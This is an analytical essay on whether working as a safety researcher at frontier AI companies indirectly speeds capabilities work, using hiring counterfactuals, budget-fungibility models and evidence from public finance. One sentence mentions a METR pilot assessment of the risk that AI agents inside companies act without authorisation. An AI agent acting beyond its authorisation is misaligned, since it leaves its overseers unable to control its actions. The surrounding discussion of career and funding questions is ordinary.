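# Does hiring safety researchers help AI companies advance capabilities? Budget and recruiting effects

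## The question and what a hire is compared with

Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI systems, and they also pay researchers to keep those systems from doing serious harm. Some people who worry about such harm think these jobs are the most useful work a technical person can do. Others suspect that hiring a safety researcher strengthens the whole company, and that a stronger company builds dangerous systems sooner, whatever the research achieves. That could be true of some jobs and not others, so someone with a job offer needs a way to estimate the effect.

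A safety hire is someone an AI company employs mainly to reduce the risks of its AI systems. Much of the work is research on alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model), or tests for dangerous abilities. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also counts people who write the rules for releasing new models and people who protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

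Capabilities work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems more able, as opposed to safer. 80,000 Hours judges that scaling contributes most to it. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more compute, which is the computing capacity a company needs to train, test and run its systems. Better algorithms and cleaner data also help.

The distinction between safety and capabilities research is not always clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer, is an alignment technique. It also made chatbots much easier to sell, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it arguably sped up the whole field.

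Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money for more powerful systems. Her count, as summarised in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, was roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The figure is rough because it combines about 200 people at OpenAI with a team of two or three at xAI, and the job has no settled definition. But even if the true number were double, one more safety researcher would noticeably enlarge a small team while adding little to the company's expenses.

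### Three indirect channels and a direct one

A safety hire could help capabilities work along three indirect channels.

The most obvious way a safety hire could help advance capabilities is by saving money. Suppose a company needs a certain amount of safety work before it can release a product, and a new researcher does that work for less than the alternative would cost. The company can then spend the savings on something else, perhaps a larger training run. How far this happens depends on fungibility, the degree to which money or compute meant for one purpose ends up being used for another. But the researcher's salary may also use up money that capabilities teams would otherwise have had.

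A reputation for taking the risks of its technology seriously may also help a company recruit researchers with ethical concerns, many of whom will do capabilities work once they arrive. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, noted that Anthropic has promoted itself on this kind of reputation since former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract AI researchers. This effect is uncertain because researchers also change employers for pay, colleagues and compute.

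The remaining indirect channel is investment. Investors may see safety staff as a sign that a company will avoid scandals and trouble with regulators, and their capital buys compute. This effect also depends on reputation, which a safety hire can damage as well as improve. Huamani described how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Any employee who cares about safety might resign publicly, so a company that seeks goodwill from such hires also takes on that risk.

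All this has to be weighed against the direct channel, the research itself. Its value is how much more the hire's work reduces risk than the next candidate's would have. Technical spillovers, such as the one from human feedback, belong in this channel and count against its value. They come from the content of the research and would occur even if the hire had no effect on budgets or reputation.

### Who argues what

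Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues against taking safety research jobs. Ellen doubts that anyone can invent general methods for containing systems while other engineers keep making them more complex. Ellen also argues that safety techniques feed into products, and that managers under competitive pressure can order staff to do research they never agreed to do. The last objection is to safetywashing, the use of safety work or safety language to look more responsible than one is, which Ellen writes helps companies "recruit idealistic capability researchers", lobby politicians and market to consumers. Ellen gives the recruiting claim only one line, names no researcher who joined for this reason and does not estimate how many there might be.

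Joe Rogero tells software engineers to stay away from these companies, but mainly for a different reason. Rogero thinks most safety work inside them enables or excuses continued scaling and fails to address the hard problems of alignment. Even a test for dangerous abilities can become a target that engineers optimise to improve a product. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark research and would like to see more of it, but does not expect one extra researcher to improve the odds by much. Ellen and Rogero can therefore agree on the advice but disagree about what would change it. Evidence that safety reputation does not affect recruiting would undermine Ellen's last argument but leave most of Rogero's argument unchanged.

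Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen directly. He rejected the claim that safety research at these companies does net harm, and added that working at one, even in a non-safety role, could be the best career step for some readers. His point about non-safety roles mattered because Ellen had complained about the nonprofit's job board, which listed openings for prompt engineers, product engineers and IT support alongside safety jobs.

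80,000 Hours has since become more cautious about those other jobs. In 2023 it thought that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could even be beneficial. After a substantial revision in August 2024, its guide advises readers to avoid most jobs outside safety, policy and security unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. By August 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, each under the label "AI safety, policy & security roles only". The advice on safety hires has barely changed since 2023. The verdict is still "it's complicated", and the guide still ranks some of these posts among the highest-impact jobs anywhere. When 80,000 Hours increased its job board's focus on AI in July 2026, it announced no new policy on AI companies (*Why we're increasing the AI focus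 of our job board*, 2026).

Bilal Chughtai (2025), in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, collected arguments on both sides just before joining a company safety team. The arguments in favour are access to unreleased models and plenty of compute, and a short path from a finding to the system it is about. A researcher outside has to hope that somebody inside reads the paper and acts on it. The arguments against are little freedom over what to study, a risk that one's views drift toward those of colleagues, and safetywashing, which Chughtai describes as the possibility that a company might exploit the work for publicity even if the work does nothing for safety or favours capabilities. Chughtai thinks the weight given to safetywashing should depend on the role and on how far one trusts the leadership. Some readers thought the post played safetywashing down. Another replied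 that companies have cheaper ways to gain goodwill than research on extinction risk.

All four write partly about whether the companies are good or bad for the world, but a hire should be judged by the change that one person makes. Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He left a large grantmaker in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models, even though he puts the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but says his decision does not depend on that. He allows that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. A particular person's work can still push the other way by enough to outweigh that effect.

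### What happens if the candidate says no

The first step in estimating a hire's effect is to choose the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the hire. This choice determines the size of the effect through every channel, and sometimes whether it is positive or negative. Three counterfactuals cover most cases.

*The next candidate fills the post.* The company has approved one position and will fill it whether or not a particular applicant accepts, so accepting adds only the difference between the two researchers. The company pays a salary either way, so the effect through money is close to zero unless one of them costs more. The effects through reputation depend on how much better known one researcher is than the other. For most applicants that difference is nothing, since few outsiders know who works on a safety team.

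If the candidate declines, the post may stay empty, either because nobody else is good enough or because a manager loses the position in the next budget round, and the money returns to the general budget. In that case, the candidate's whole output counts as an effect of the hire. The effect on money is the opposite of what critics fear, because accepting the job keeps a salary and some compute out of a budget that pays largely for capabilities work. The company also gets the full reputational benefit of one more safety researcher, so the hire has its full effect on recruiting and investors.

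*The company creates an extra post.* It had no vacancy but wants this person. Again, all of the person's output counts, and so does all of the reputational benefit, which may be large if the person is well known. If the salary comes from the general budget, the effect is the same as with an empty post. If it comes from a fixed safety allocation, it displaces other safety spending, perhaps on a colleague or an experiment, and the value of that has to be subtracted from the total.

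| Without this hire | Direct value of accepting | Money | Recruits and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate fills the post | Gap between two researchers | Near zero | Gap between two reputations |
| Post stays empty | Candidate's whole output | Less for capabilities work | Full effect of one more safety researcher |
| No extra post | Whole output, minus any safety spending it displaces | Depends on which budget pays | Full effect, larger for a well-known name |

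Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Say the candidate would produce 10 units of risk reduction a year and the next candidate 8. The post costs $1 million a year in pay and compute, and 70 cents of each extra dollar in the general budget goes to capabilities work. Put the chance that the next candidate fills the post at 70%, the chance that it stays empty at 20%, and the chance that it is an extra post, paid for out of the general budget, at 10%. The expected direct value is then

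0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.4 units a year.

About two thirds of that comes from the two less likely cases. If the next candidate were nearly as good, at 9 units, the total would fall only to 3.7. Capabilities work loses an expected 0.3 × $700,000, or $210,000 a year. With numbers like these, a candidate learns more by finding out whether the post would stay empty than by working out how good the next candidate is.

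The same arithmetic applies to both the benefits and the harms of a hire, but people who say "someone else would do it anyway" tend to discount only one of them. If the next candidate would fill the post, accepting it adds less research and also does less for the company's reputation. Replaceability alone therefore cannot turn a good job into a bad one. That can happen when the candidates differ much more in fame than in ability, as when a famous researcher's replacement would be almost as able but unknown. Accepting then adds very little research but a good deal of reputation, which is about the worst combination for someone who shares Ellen's worry.

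### Which case is likely

AI companies can lose safety capacity, as OpenAI has. In spring 2024 several senior members left its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, reportedly because they never received the share of compute that the company had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff once focused on the safety of highly capable systems had left by that August. A successor group, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Its six members moved to research and product teams, according to a Chinese-language article, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026). The money for their salaries moved to those teams too, roughly as it would if a safety post were left unfilled.

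These decisions don't show that a post normally stays empty when a candidate declines an offer, because they concerned whole teams, and moving people is different from cutting the work. OpenAI's chief research officer said that a later reorganisation would bring safety into decisions about models and releases earlier and more directly. Even the facts can be disputed. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and that the company answered that the team remained.

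For an ordinary opening, the effect of a candidate declining the job depends largely on what limits the company's hiring. Chughtai reports that many more people want to work on these safety teams than the companies have capacity to hire. If capacity means a fixed number of seats, the job goes to the next candidate. 80,000 Hours describes something closer to a quality bar. It says that some of these roles are very hard to fill because they demand skill, often years of experience and a thorough grasp of the risks, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. If a company hires everyone above a bar, nobody replaces the candidate who declines, and the company has one fewer researcher.

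Both descriptions can be true, since a company can have hundreds of applicants but only three who could lead a project. Chughtai calls the field short of talent in one passage and crowded with applicants in another, and concludes that a successful candidate's replaceability is "pretty unclear". No company publishes its ranking of applicants, so the evidence consists of impressions from people close to the hiring. A junior researcher in a popular area should probably lean toward expecting that someone else would fill the post, and a senior specialist toward expecting that it would stay empty. The candidate can also ask whether the company had approved the position before the application arrived, how long it has been open, and what happened to the last position that nobody accepted.

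80,000 Hours is sceptical of relying on replaceability at all. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that its recipient would do the work better than the runner-up. The nonprofit gives this as a warning to people who would take harmful jobs on the theory that someone else would do the same harm. For a safety post, the same point is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that the person hired would do better safety work than the runner-up.

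Hiring the runner-up can also leave a vacancy at a nonprofit or a rival company. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical safety workers worldwide. In a field that small, the next candidate for a senior post may well be doing safety research already. Whichever candidate doesn't take the post will also have to do something else. One reader of Chughtai's post argued that outside funding was so tight that somebody would end up without a safety job, while another said funding was abundant. A candidate with a firm outside offer can compare the two jobs without resolving that disagreement.

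### Who works there if safety-minded people refuse

The strongest reply to Ellen concerns the replacement's character more than their skill. One reader commented under Ellen's post that if you declined the job, the person who took it would on average be less able and less motivated by safety. The safetywashing would continue, only slightly less effectively, at a company with one fewer person who worried about the danger. The reader added that beliefs in an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive colleague who takes the danger seriously shifts everyone's views a little. Chughtai has some sympathy with this argument and would much rather companies employed such people than status-climbers who care less about the mission.

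If that is right, filling the post is worth more than a comparison of the two candidates' research output suggests, because they also differ in what they would say in a meeting or refuse to sign. The evidence for this influence is mixed. Chughtai points out that OpenAI's staff had enough power in 2023 to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him. But some very senior safety employees left the company months later after failing to change its priorities from within. The reader who made the case for joining also conceded elsewhere that the company will change the newcomer.

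Rogero answers that "better me than the alternative" depends on three assumptions: the newcomer will not advance capabilities more than whoever would be hired instead, the newcomer's work will meaningfully improve safety, and no better route exists outside the company, such as in policy. Rogero accepts that the first may be true, doubts the second and calls the third an unforced error.

Asked whether it would be better to have less competent people in these roles, Ellen said yes, and objected to treating the choice as an individual one. Ellen argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the companies, a whole community would withdraw and the public would notice. This undercuts the reply about replacements less than it seems to, since a mass refusal would leave the companies with the staff that the reply warns of. But it does change what a hire is compared with.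 When one person refuses, the offer usually goes to the next candidate on the list. When everyone on the list refuses, posts stay empty or go to people far below the old bar, and the company loses both the research and the benefits of its safety reputation. An adviser whose recommendation sways hundreds of readers has to estimate the effects of a mass refusal, while a single candidate, whose refusal few others will hear about, mostly has to consider the effects of one person refusing.

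## Working out whether a hire frees money or uses it

A company pays for its safety researchers' salaries and compute. Anyone who thinks hiring them leaves the company with more money for capabilities work has to explain where the extra money comes from.

A safety hire could save the company money in three ways. The hire may accept less pay than the person who would otherwise have taken the job. A charity or government may pay for safety work that the company would otherwise have funded itself. Or the hire may do work that counts as safety but that a product team would otherwise have paid for. How much of the saving goes to capabilities work depends on how the company sets its safety budget.

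### A company that spends a fixed share on safety

Economists have studied the same problem in foreign aid, where a donor might pay for schools and the recipient government might then cut its own school budget to buy weapons. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu) defines aid as fungible to the extent that the government can treat it as ordinary revenue. *Buying Influence* (Hagen, 2002) models a donor and a government that each have a fixed budget and disagree about how to divide the total. The model applies to an AI company with little change.

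Suppose a company divides a budget B between safety, S, and capabilities work, C, which for now includes everything that isn't safety. The company tries to maximize a ln S + (1 − a) ln C, where a, between 0 and 1, represents how much it cares about safety. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar on either side is worth less than the one before. The last dollar is worth the same on both sides at the best split, so a/S = (1 − a)/C, and S is a fixed share a of all the resources available, whoever supplied them.

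Now an outsider gives an amount g for safety. Total resources are B + g, and the company wants a(B + g) of that to go to safety. The gift already covers g, so the company pays only a(B + g) − g itself. The rest of its budget goes to capabilities work:

C = B − [a(B + g) − g] = (1 − a)B + (1 − a)g

The gift raises C by (1 − a)g. With B = 100, a = 5% and g = 1, the company's own safety spending falls from 5 to 4.05, and capabilities spending rises from 95 to 95.95. Total safety spending, including the gift, rises by only 0.05. An unrestricted gift of the same size would have had the same result.

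The formula holds as long as the company still spends some of its own money on safety, which it does whenever the gift is smaller than its planned safety spending. The exact limit is aB/(1 − a), or 5.26 in this example. Above that limit, the company has no safety spending of its own left to withdraw, so every further dollar adds to safety. A gift of 10 would leave the company spending all 100 of its own on capabilities work, a rise of 5, while safety spending doubled to 10. At a large company, one person's pay is far below the limit. Hagen also found that who moves first makes no difference, so a small donor gains nothing by announcing the gift before the company sets its budget.

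A company may also treat only part of the gift as its own to reallocate. If fungibility is 0.5, capabilities work rises by half as much, 0.475 instead of 0.95. Donors try to lower this figure by requiring recipients to spend the aid on top of what they would have spent anyway. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain that such conditions are hard to enforce because the donor has to guess what the recipient would have spent without the aid, usually from past budgets. Those are unreliable because a government's revenue can change by more than the aid is worth from one year to the next. AI companies' budgets have been growing fast, so last year's safety spending is an even poorer guide to what a company would have spent this year.

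### Taking less pay than the next candidate

Suppose a safety hire would cost the company $800,000 a year in pay and compute, and the next candidate would cost $1 million for the same work. The $200,000 difference is a wage discount, and in the model it has the same effect as a gift to the company's safety budget. If a is 5%, the company spends $10,000 of it on more safety and $190,000 on capabilities work. Using Olson's headcount, which put safety staff at 3.4% of the total, would raise the capabilities figure only to $193,200.

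The $190,000 is probably also too high because C includes lawyers, sales staff and office rent. If 70 cents of each extra dollar in the general budget goes to capabilities work, as in the earlier example, the figure falls to $133,000. Either amount is small for a company that spends billions on compute. If the roughly 373 safety staff in Olson's count each gave up $200,000, the four companies together would gain about $71 million a year for other uses.

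The company's saving is the difference between the hire's pay and what it would have paid the next candidate. A researcher who could earn twice as much in finance has made a real sacrifice, but the company saves nothing if the runner-up would have made the same one. If the hire negotiates higher pay than the runner-up would have, less money is left for capabilities work. A hire who forgoes shares in the company reduces dilution for its shareholders somewhat but doesn't change its cash budget.

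In this model, people who take a pay cut to work on safety, which some think of as a donation, are donating to the company, and it spends 95% of the money on things other than safety. A hire who worries about that can ask for full pay and give the difference away. Tax may take part of the difference, and some recipients will refuse it. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

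If the company instead creates an extra safety post at $800,000 a year and leaves the rest of its safety spending alone, capabilities work loses the full $800,000. But a company that holds safety at a fixed share would cut $800,000 from other safety spending, and capabilities work would lose nothing. So the assumption that sends the savings from a wage discount to capabilities work also means that an extra safety post takes no money from capabilities teams. A critic can't assume that money leaves the safety budget in the first case but stays there in the second, and a defender can't assume the opposite.

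The table applies the same degree of fungibility to both cases, with a at 5%.

| Fungibility | $200,000 discount adds to capabilities work | Extra $800,000 post takes from capabilities work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 0.5 | $95,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.9 | $171,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 | $190,000 | $0 |

At a fungibility of 0.5, a hire who takes the discount frees money on average only if there was more than about an 81% chance that the next candidate would have filled the post. At 0.9, the threshold falls to 32%. The threshold is higher for most hires, because they take a smaller discount or none.

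### When an outsider pays

Outside money can have the same effect as a wage discount. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop explain in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* that when aid funds a project the government would have undertaken anyway, it in effect pays for something else. Similarly, a grant for safety work at an AI company frees the company's money only to the extent that the company would have done that work without the grant.

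A for-profit company could get such a grant from the Alignment Project, an alignment research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists for-profit entities among the eligible applicants. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. This protects the fund from paying for work that never gets done, but not from paying for work the recipient would have funded itself, because the milestone reports would look the same in either case.

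OpenAI also gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million for research outside the big AI companies. If the grant added to OpenAI's safety spending, it left less money for capabilities work. But if OpenAI counted it toward a fixed share of its budget for safety, it replaced in-house safety research.

Most outside funding never enters a company's accounts but can still save it money. METR has taken no payment from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act without authorisation. METR's *Why donate?* presents this work to potential donors. If the companies had been planning to commission a similar assessment, donors would have saved them the fee. But a company that pays for an assessment of itself undermines the assessment's independence, so donors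 who fund this kind of work probably displace little company spending.

When an outside researcher publishes a cheaper way to stop chatbots giving dangerous advice, every company that would have developed the method itself saves that cost, and none of them pays the researcher's salary. So a candidate who turns down a company job to avoid subsidising capabilities work may subsidise more of it by doing the same commercially useful research at a nonprofit.

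### Safety work that a product team would have bought

Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers. The developer first trains the language model on safety data, then bargains with each agency over the fee, and the agencies can then add safety training of their own. A safer language model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it. The developer therefore invests in safety even though, in the basic version of Tsoy's economic model, it bears none of the cost of accidents.

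A company may invest less in safety training than would be best for the industry, because its customers capture part of the benefit through bargaining. But it still wants to buy some safety training for profit, and a safety hire who supplies part of that training saves the company from buying it elsewhere. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday failures, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Work aimed at a catastrophe that no customer has yet experienced is much less likely to replace product spending.

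Many safety jobs include some work that a product team would otherwise pay for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that safety is itself an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent, and that some design choices may improve both. Suppose a hire costs $1 million a year and spends 40% of the time on problems that a product team would otherwise have paid $400,000 to solve. The hire then costs the company a net $600,000 compared with leaving the post empty, but makes no financial difference if the runner-up would have divided the time in the same way. This calculation should include only the saved wages, because technical spillovers count against the direct value of the hire's work.

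### Fixed standards, legal minimums and growing budgets

The fixed share is a simplifying assumption, and companies may set their safety spending in other ways. Suppose a company must meet a certain safety standard before it can release a model and sees no value in exceeding it. A gift of 1 then lowers its own safety spending by the full 1, from 5 to 4, and the $200,000 discount frees all $200,000. If the standard gets harder to meet as models become more capable, some of the saving goes back into safety. For example, a company that must spend $1 on safety for every $19 on capabilities behaves just like one with a fixed share of 5%.

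A standard can also make a hire valuable for reasons unrelated to pay. If one test is delaying a release and few people know how to run it, hiring someone who can brings forward the revenue from the whole product, which could be worth far more to the company than any wage discount. A candidate can ask whether the team's work holds up releases, and whether the company would delay a release if the post were empty.

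The effect of a legal minimum depends on whether it applies to results or to the company's own spending. If it applies to results, the company can use donated or discounted work to meet it, and every dollar saved is free for other uses, as with a fixed standard. If it applies to spending, it limits how much the company can shift to other uses. With a minimum of 4.5 in the earlier example, the company can't cut its own safety spending to 4.05, so a gift of 1 raises capabilities work by 0.5 instead of 0.95. With a minimum of 5 or more, the gift frees no money.

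It is less certain whether requiring a minimum level of safety investment raises safety overall. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models such minimums for a general developer and the specialist firms that adapt its technology, and finds that a weak minimum can reduce safety. Tsoy, who uses a different cost function and adds competition among the specialists, finds no such effect. In that model, minimums raise investment, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

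Sometimes a company has no general safety budget. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the idea of a budget fits a developer that wants safety for its own sake, or one that will make concessions to worried staff up to some total limit. It fits badly when the company is responding to regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because then the company does whatever satisfies them. In that case, a hire who does what these groups demand saves the company the money it would have spent meeting the demand another way. A hire who works on a danger they have never heard of doesn't replace any other spending, since the company would not have paid for that work.

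All of this assumes that the company has a fixed amount to spend. If its budget doubles from 100 to 200 and safety's share stays at 5%, safety spending grows from 5 to 10 and capabilities spending from 95 to 190. The company can then create safety posts without cutting anything, though it could still have spent that money elsewhere. When safety budgets grow faster than the supply of good candidates, some of the money may go unspent, and a candidate who accepts a post keeps it from returning to the general budget. And if a company can raise as much capital as it can profitably use, saving $200,000 just means it raises $200,000 less, and capabilities work is unaffected.

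### Whether a richer company buys more safety

Some people think freed money could be good for safety. Redwood Research argues this for the case of a developer that shares the safety advocate's beliefs but feels rushed by competitors. If each increase in its speed of progress is worth less than the last, then anything that makes the developer more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety. For example, a company needs a comfortable lead to have time for an extra month of testing. Redwood adds that the effect is weaker in practice than it first appears, because advances spread to rivals through products, job moves, conversations and hacking, which shrinks the lead.

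Spending more on safety is also different from being safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that race to build a dangerous technology and divide their compute between safety and performance. In their equations, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to

S^α / C^(θβ)

where S and C are the compute it spends on safety and on performance, α and β measure how quickly each responds to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its odds by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds fall by about 16%, although safety spending has doubled. With θ at 0.5 they rise by about 19%. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems, so the model can't settle which case applies.

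Jensen and colleagues found that small subsidies to a single developer lower safety unless θ is low. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can turn its attention to safety. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often does harm. A safety researcher who accepts a lower wage gives their employer a very small subsidy, so in this model, believing that the employer is a bit more responsible than its rivals isn't enough to justify the discount.

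Evidence from ordinary firms gives the slack argument some support. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from American workplaces to company finances and found more injuries at firms with more debt. They also studied three shocks to firms' cash: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the 2007–2008 financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. A fairly large rise in cash flow (one standard deviation) went with roughly 8% to 12% fewer injuries. Safety spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to demonstrate, so it is easy to cut when money is short.

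But a boom can have the opposite effect. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines, where no single mine controls world prices. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, injuries per worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules by 0.13%. At higher prices, each hour spent on training or repairs meant more lost revenue. When the price rose for a different metal that the same owner mined at another site, injuries at the first mine fell. That mine apparently received some of the owner's extra cash, while its own output was worth no more than before.

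A wage discount resembles the second case, since it gives the company cash without making its products more valuable. But AI companies are also in a boom, which raises the cost of every week that a researcher or a cluster of chips spends on safety. The comparison with mines is also loose, because an injured miner costs the mine money in insurance and wages, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

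The company would have to spend much of the freed money on safety for slack to turn a wage discount into a benefit. Under the 5% rule, $19 goes to other uses for every $1 that goes to safety, so the discount does net good only if a dollar of safety spending helps more than 19 times as much as a dollar of other spending harms. If slack led the company to spend 20% of the freed money on safety, that threshold would fall to 4 times.

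## Checking how freely money and compute move inside organisations

In the budget formula, a company that treats every saved dollar as its own spends 95 cents of it on work other than safety, while a company that never moves money between purposes spends none of it on other work. AI companies don't publish accounts detailed enough to show where they fall between those extremes. Governments publish accounts with enough detail, and since the late 1960s economists have used them to track what happens to money given for a specific purpose.

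### Grants to local governments

A no-strings grant from central government makes a town richer, just as a rise in its residents' incomes would. Residents should therefore want to spend a little of the grant on better public services and get the rest back as lower taxes. Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, put the predicted rise in spending at 5% to 10% of the grant for most American states. Studies of actual grants found much larger rises, some near 100%. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect because "money seems to stick where it hits". A later review, also titled *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008), reported that an extra dollar of residents' income raises local spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raises it by 30 cents to a full dollar.

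Some of that gap may come from how researchers measured it. A state that badly wants roads will lobby for highway grants and also spend its own money on highways, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. Brian Knight, whose work Inman covers, first found that a dollar of federal highway money raised state highway spending by a dollar. He then looked only at differences in grants that came from the seniority and party of a state's members of Congress, which have little to do with how much the state wants roads. The dollar-for-dollar effect disappeared, though a partial one may have remained. Similarly, if an AI company's safety spending rises after it hires a famous safety researcher, the hire may not have caused the increase, since leaders who had become more worried about safety would have done both.

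Inman gives particular weight to studies by Nora Gordon, Helen Ladd, Monica Singhal, and Matz Dahlberg and colleagues. All four studies examine windfalls that the recipients had not lobbied for. Their results convert to the budget model's fungibility scale. If a dollar of aid raises spending by k and a dollar of ordinary income raises it by a, fungibility is (1 − k)/(1 − a).

| Study | Windfall | Extra spending per dollar | Implied fungibility |
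|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | US school aid that changed after a census | $1.00 in the first year, almost none after three years | 0, rising to nearly 1 |
| Ladd | State tax revenue after the 1986 federal tax reform | $0.40, against $0.03 from ordinary income | 0.62 |
| Singhal | Tobacco companies' legal settlement with US states | $0.20 on tobacco control, against about zero from ordinary income | 0.80 |
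| Dahlberg and colleagues | Swedish aid to places that had lost more than 2% of their people to out-migration | $1.00 | 0 |

Ladd, Singhal and Dahlberg found effects that lasted. The school districts Gordon studied spent all the new money at first, but within three years they had given most of it back to residents by raising less in local taxes. A researcher who looked only at the first year would have concluded that school aid isn't fungible at all.

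Inman thinks politics explains the effect best, because voters can't fully control what officials do with a grant. That fits the finding that large school districts in New York State, with more than 20,000 students, spent all of each aid dollar, while smaller districts treated aid much like residents' income. Choi, Laibson and Madrian, in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, found something similar in one firm's pension plan. When the firm chose how to invest the contributions it added, employees ignored that choice in investing their own. When the firm let them decide both, they treated the two sums as one. So money is more likely to stay in its original budget if a safety lead controls one budget and a capabilities lead controls another than if one executive divides everything at once.

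### Foreign aid and the divisions of a firm

Feyzioglu and colleagues tested whether foreign aid is fungible. Governments that received cheap loans for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending on those sectors and used the money elsewhere. Only loans for transport and communications went entirely to their intended purpose. Across 14 countries, each dollar of aid raised total government spending by nearly a dollar, but in a wider group of 38 the rise was about a third of that.

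Nicolas Van de Sijpe argued in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (2013) that earlier studies had exaggerated how much aid displaces governments' own spending. Much aid never enters the recipient's budget. When a donor pays a foreign adviser directly, the health ministry's accounts show no increase, and a researcher who counts the adviser's fee as aid to the ministry will wrongly infer that the government withdrew the same amount. Van de Sijpe separated this aid from aid that does enter the budget, and found that technical assistance to schools and health services displaced little or no public spending. Much outside funding for AI safety similarly bypasses AI companies' budgets, because it goes to nonprofits and universities.

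Money can also move between projects in the same sector. Dominique van de Walle and Ren Mu studied a project that paid Vietnamese provinces to repair rural roads. The provinces repaired less than the project intended but built more new roads, so the aid still went to roads. AI companies also move resources between safety projects. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a set of "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for another of its safety goals. Someone who joins to work on one safety problem could see the team's money go to another without any of it reaching capabilities work.

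The closest comparison to an AI company is a firm with several divisions. Owen Lamont's 1997 study *Cash Flow and Investment* examined oil companies after the 1986 collapse in oil prices left them with less cash. Many of them also owned businesses unrelated to oil, whose prospects had not changed. Lamont compared 40 of these businesses, owned by 26 companies, with others in their industries and found that the oil companies cut investment in them. The cuts fell mostly on businesses that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before. A safety team that brings in little revenue closely resembles those subsidised businesses, and might be among the first to lose funding if money ran short.

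Cash moves between divisions, but less freely than the budget model assumes. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found in a 1998 study that a division's investment depends on the cash that other divisions earn, but much more on the cash it earns itself. They also found that divisions with better opportunities didn't get more of the shared cash.

### How much of this applies to an AI company

An AI company's leaders can reassign people and chips within weeks without a vote, which makes its money more fungible than a government's, though separate managers and allocations reduce this. For a single budget year, a fungibility of 0.3 to 0.8 seems a fair reading of the evidence, with higher values over several years given what happened in Gordon's school districts. At 0.3, the $200,000 wage discount in the earlier example adds $57,000 to work other than safety, and an extra $800,000 post takes $560,000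 from it. At 0.8, the discount adds $152,000 and the post takes $160,000. Nobody has measured fungibility inside an AI company, so the range could easily be wrong.

Unlike a grant, a wage discount also isn't labelled as money for safety. If the safety team has a budget in dollars, its manager can spend the saving on something else the team needs. But if the company allots the team a number of posts instead, the saving never reaches the manager, so a flypaper effect can't keep it in the team. A candidate can ask which kind of budget the team has.

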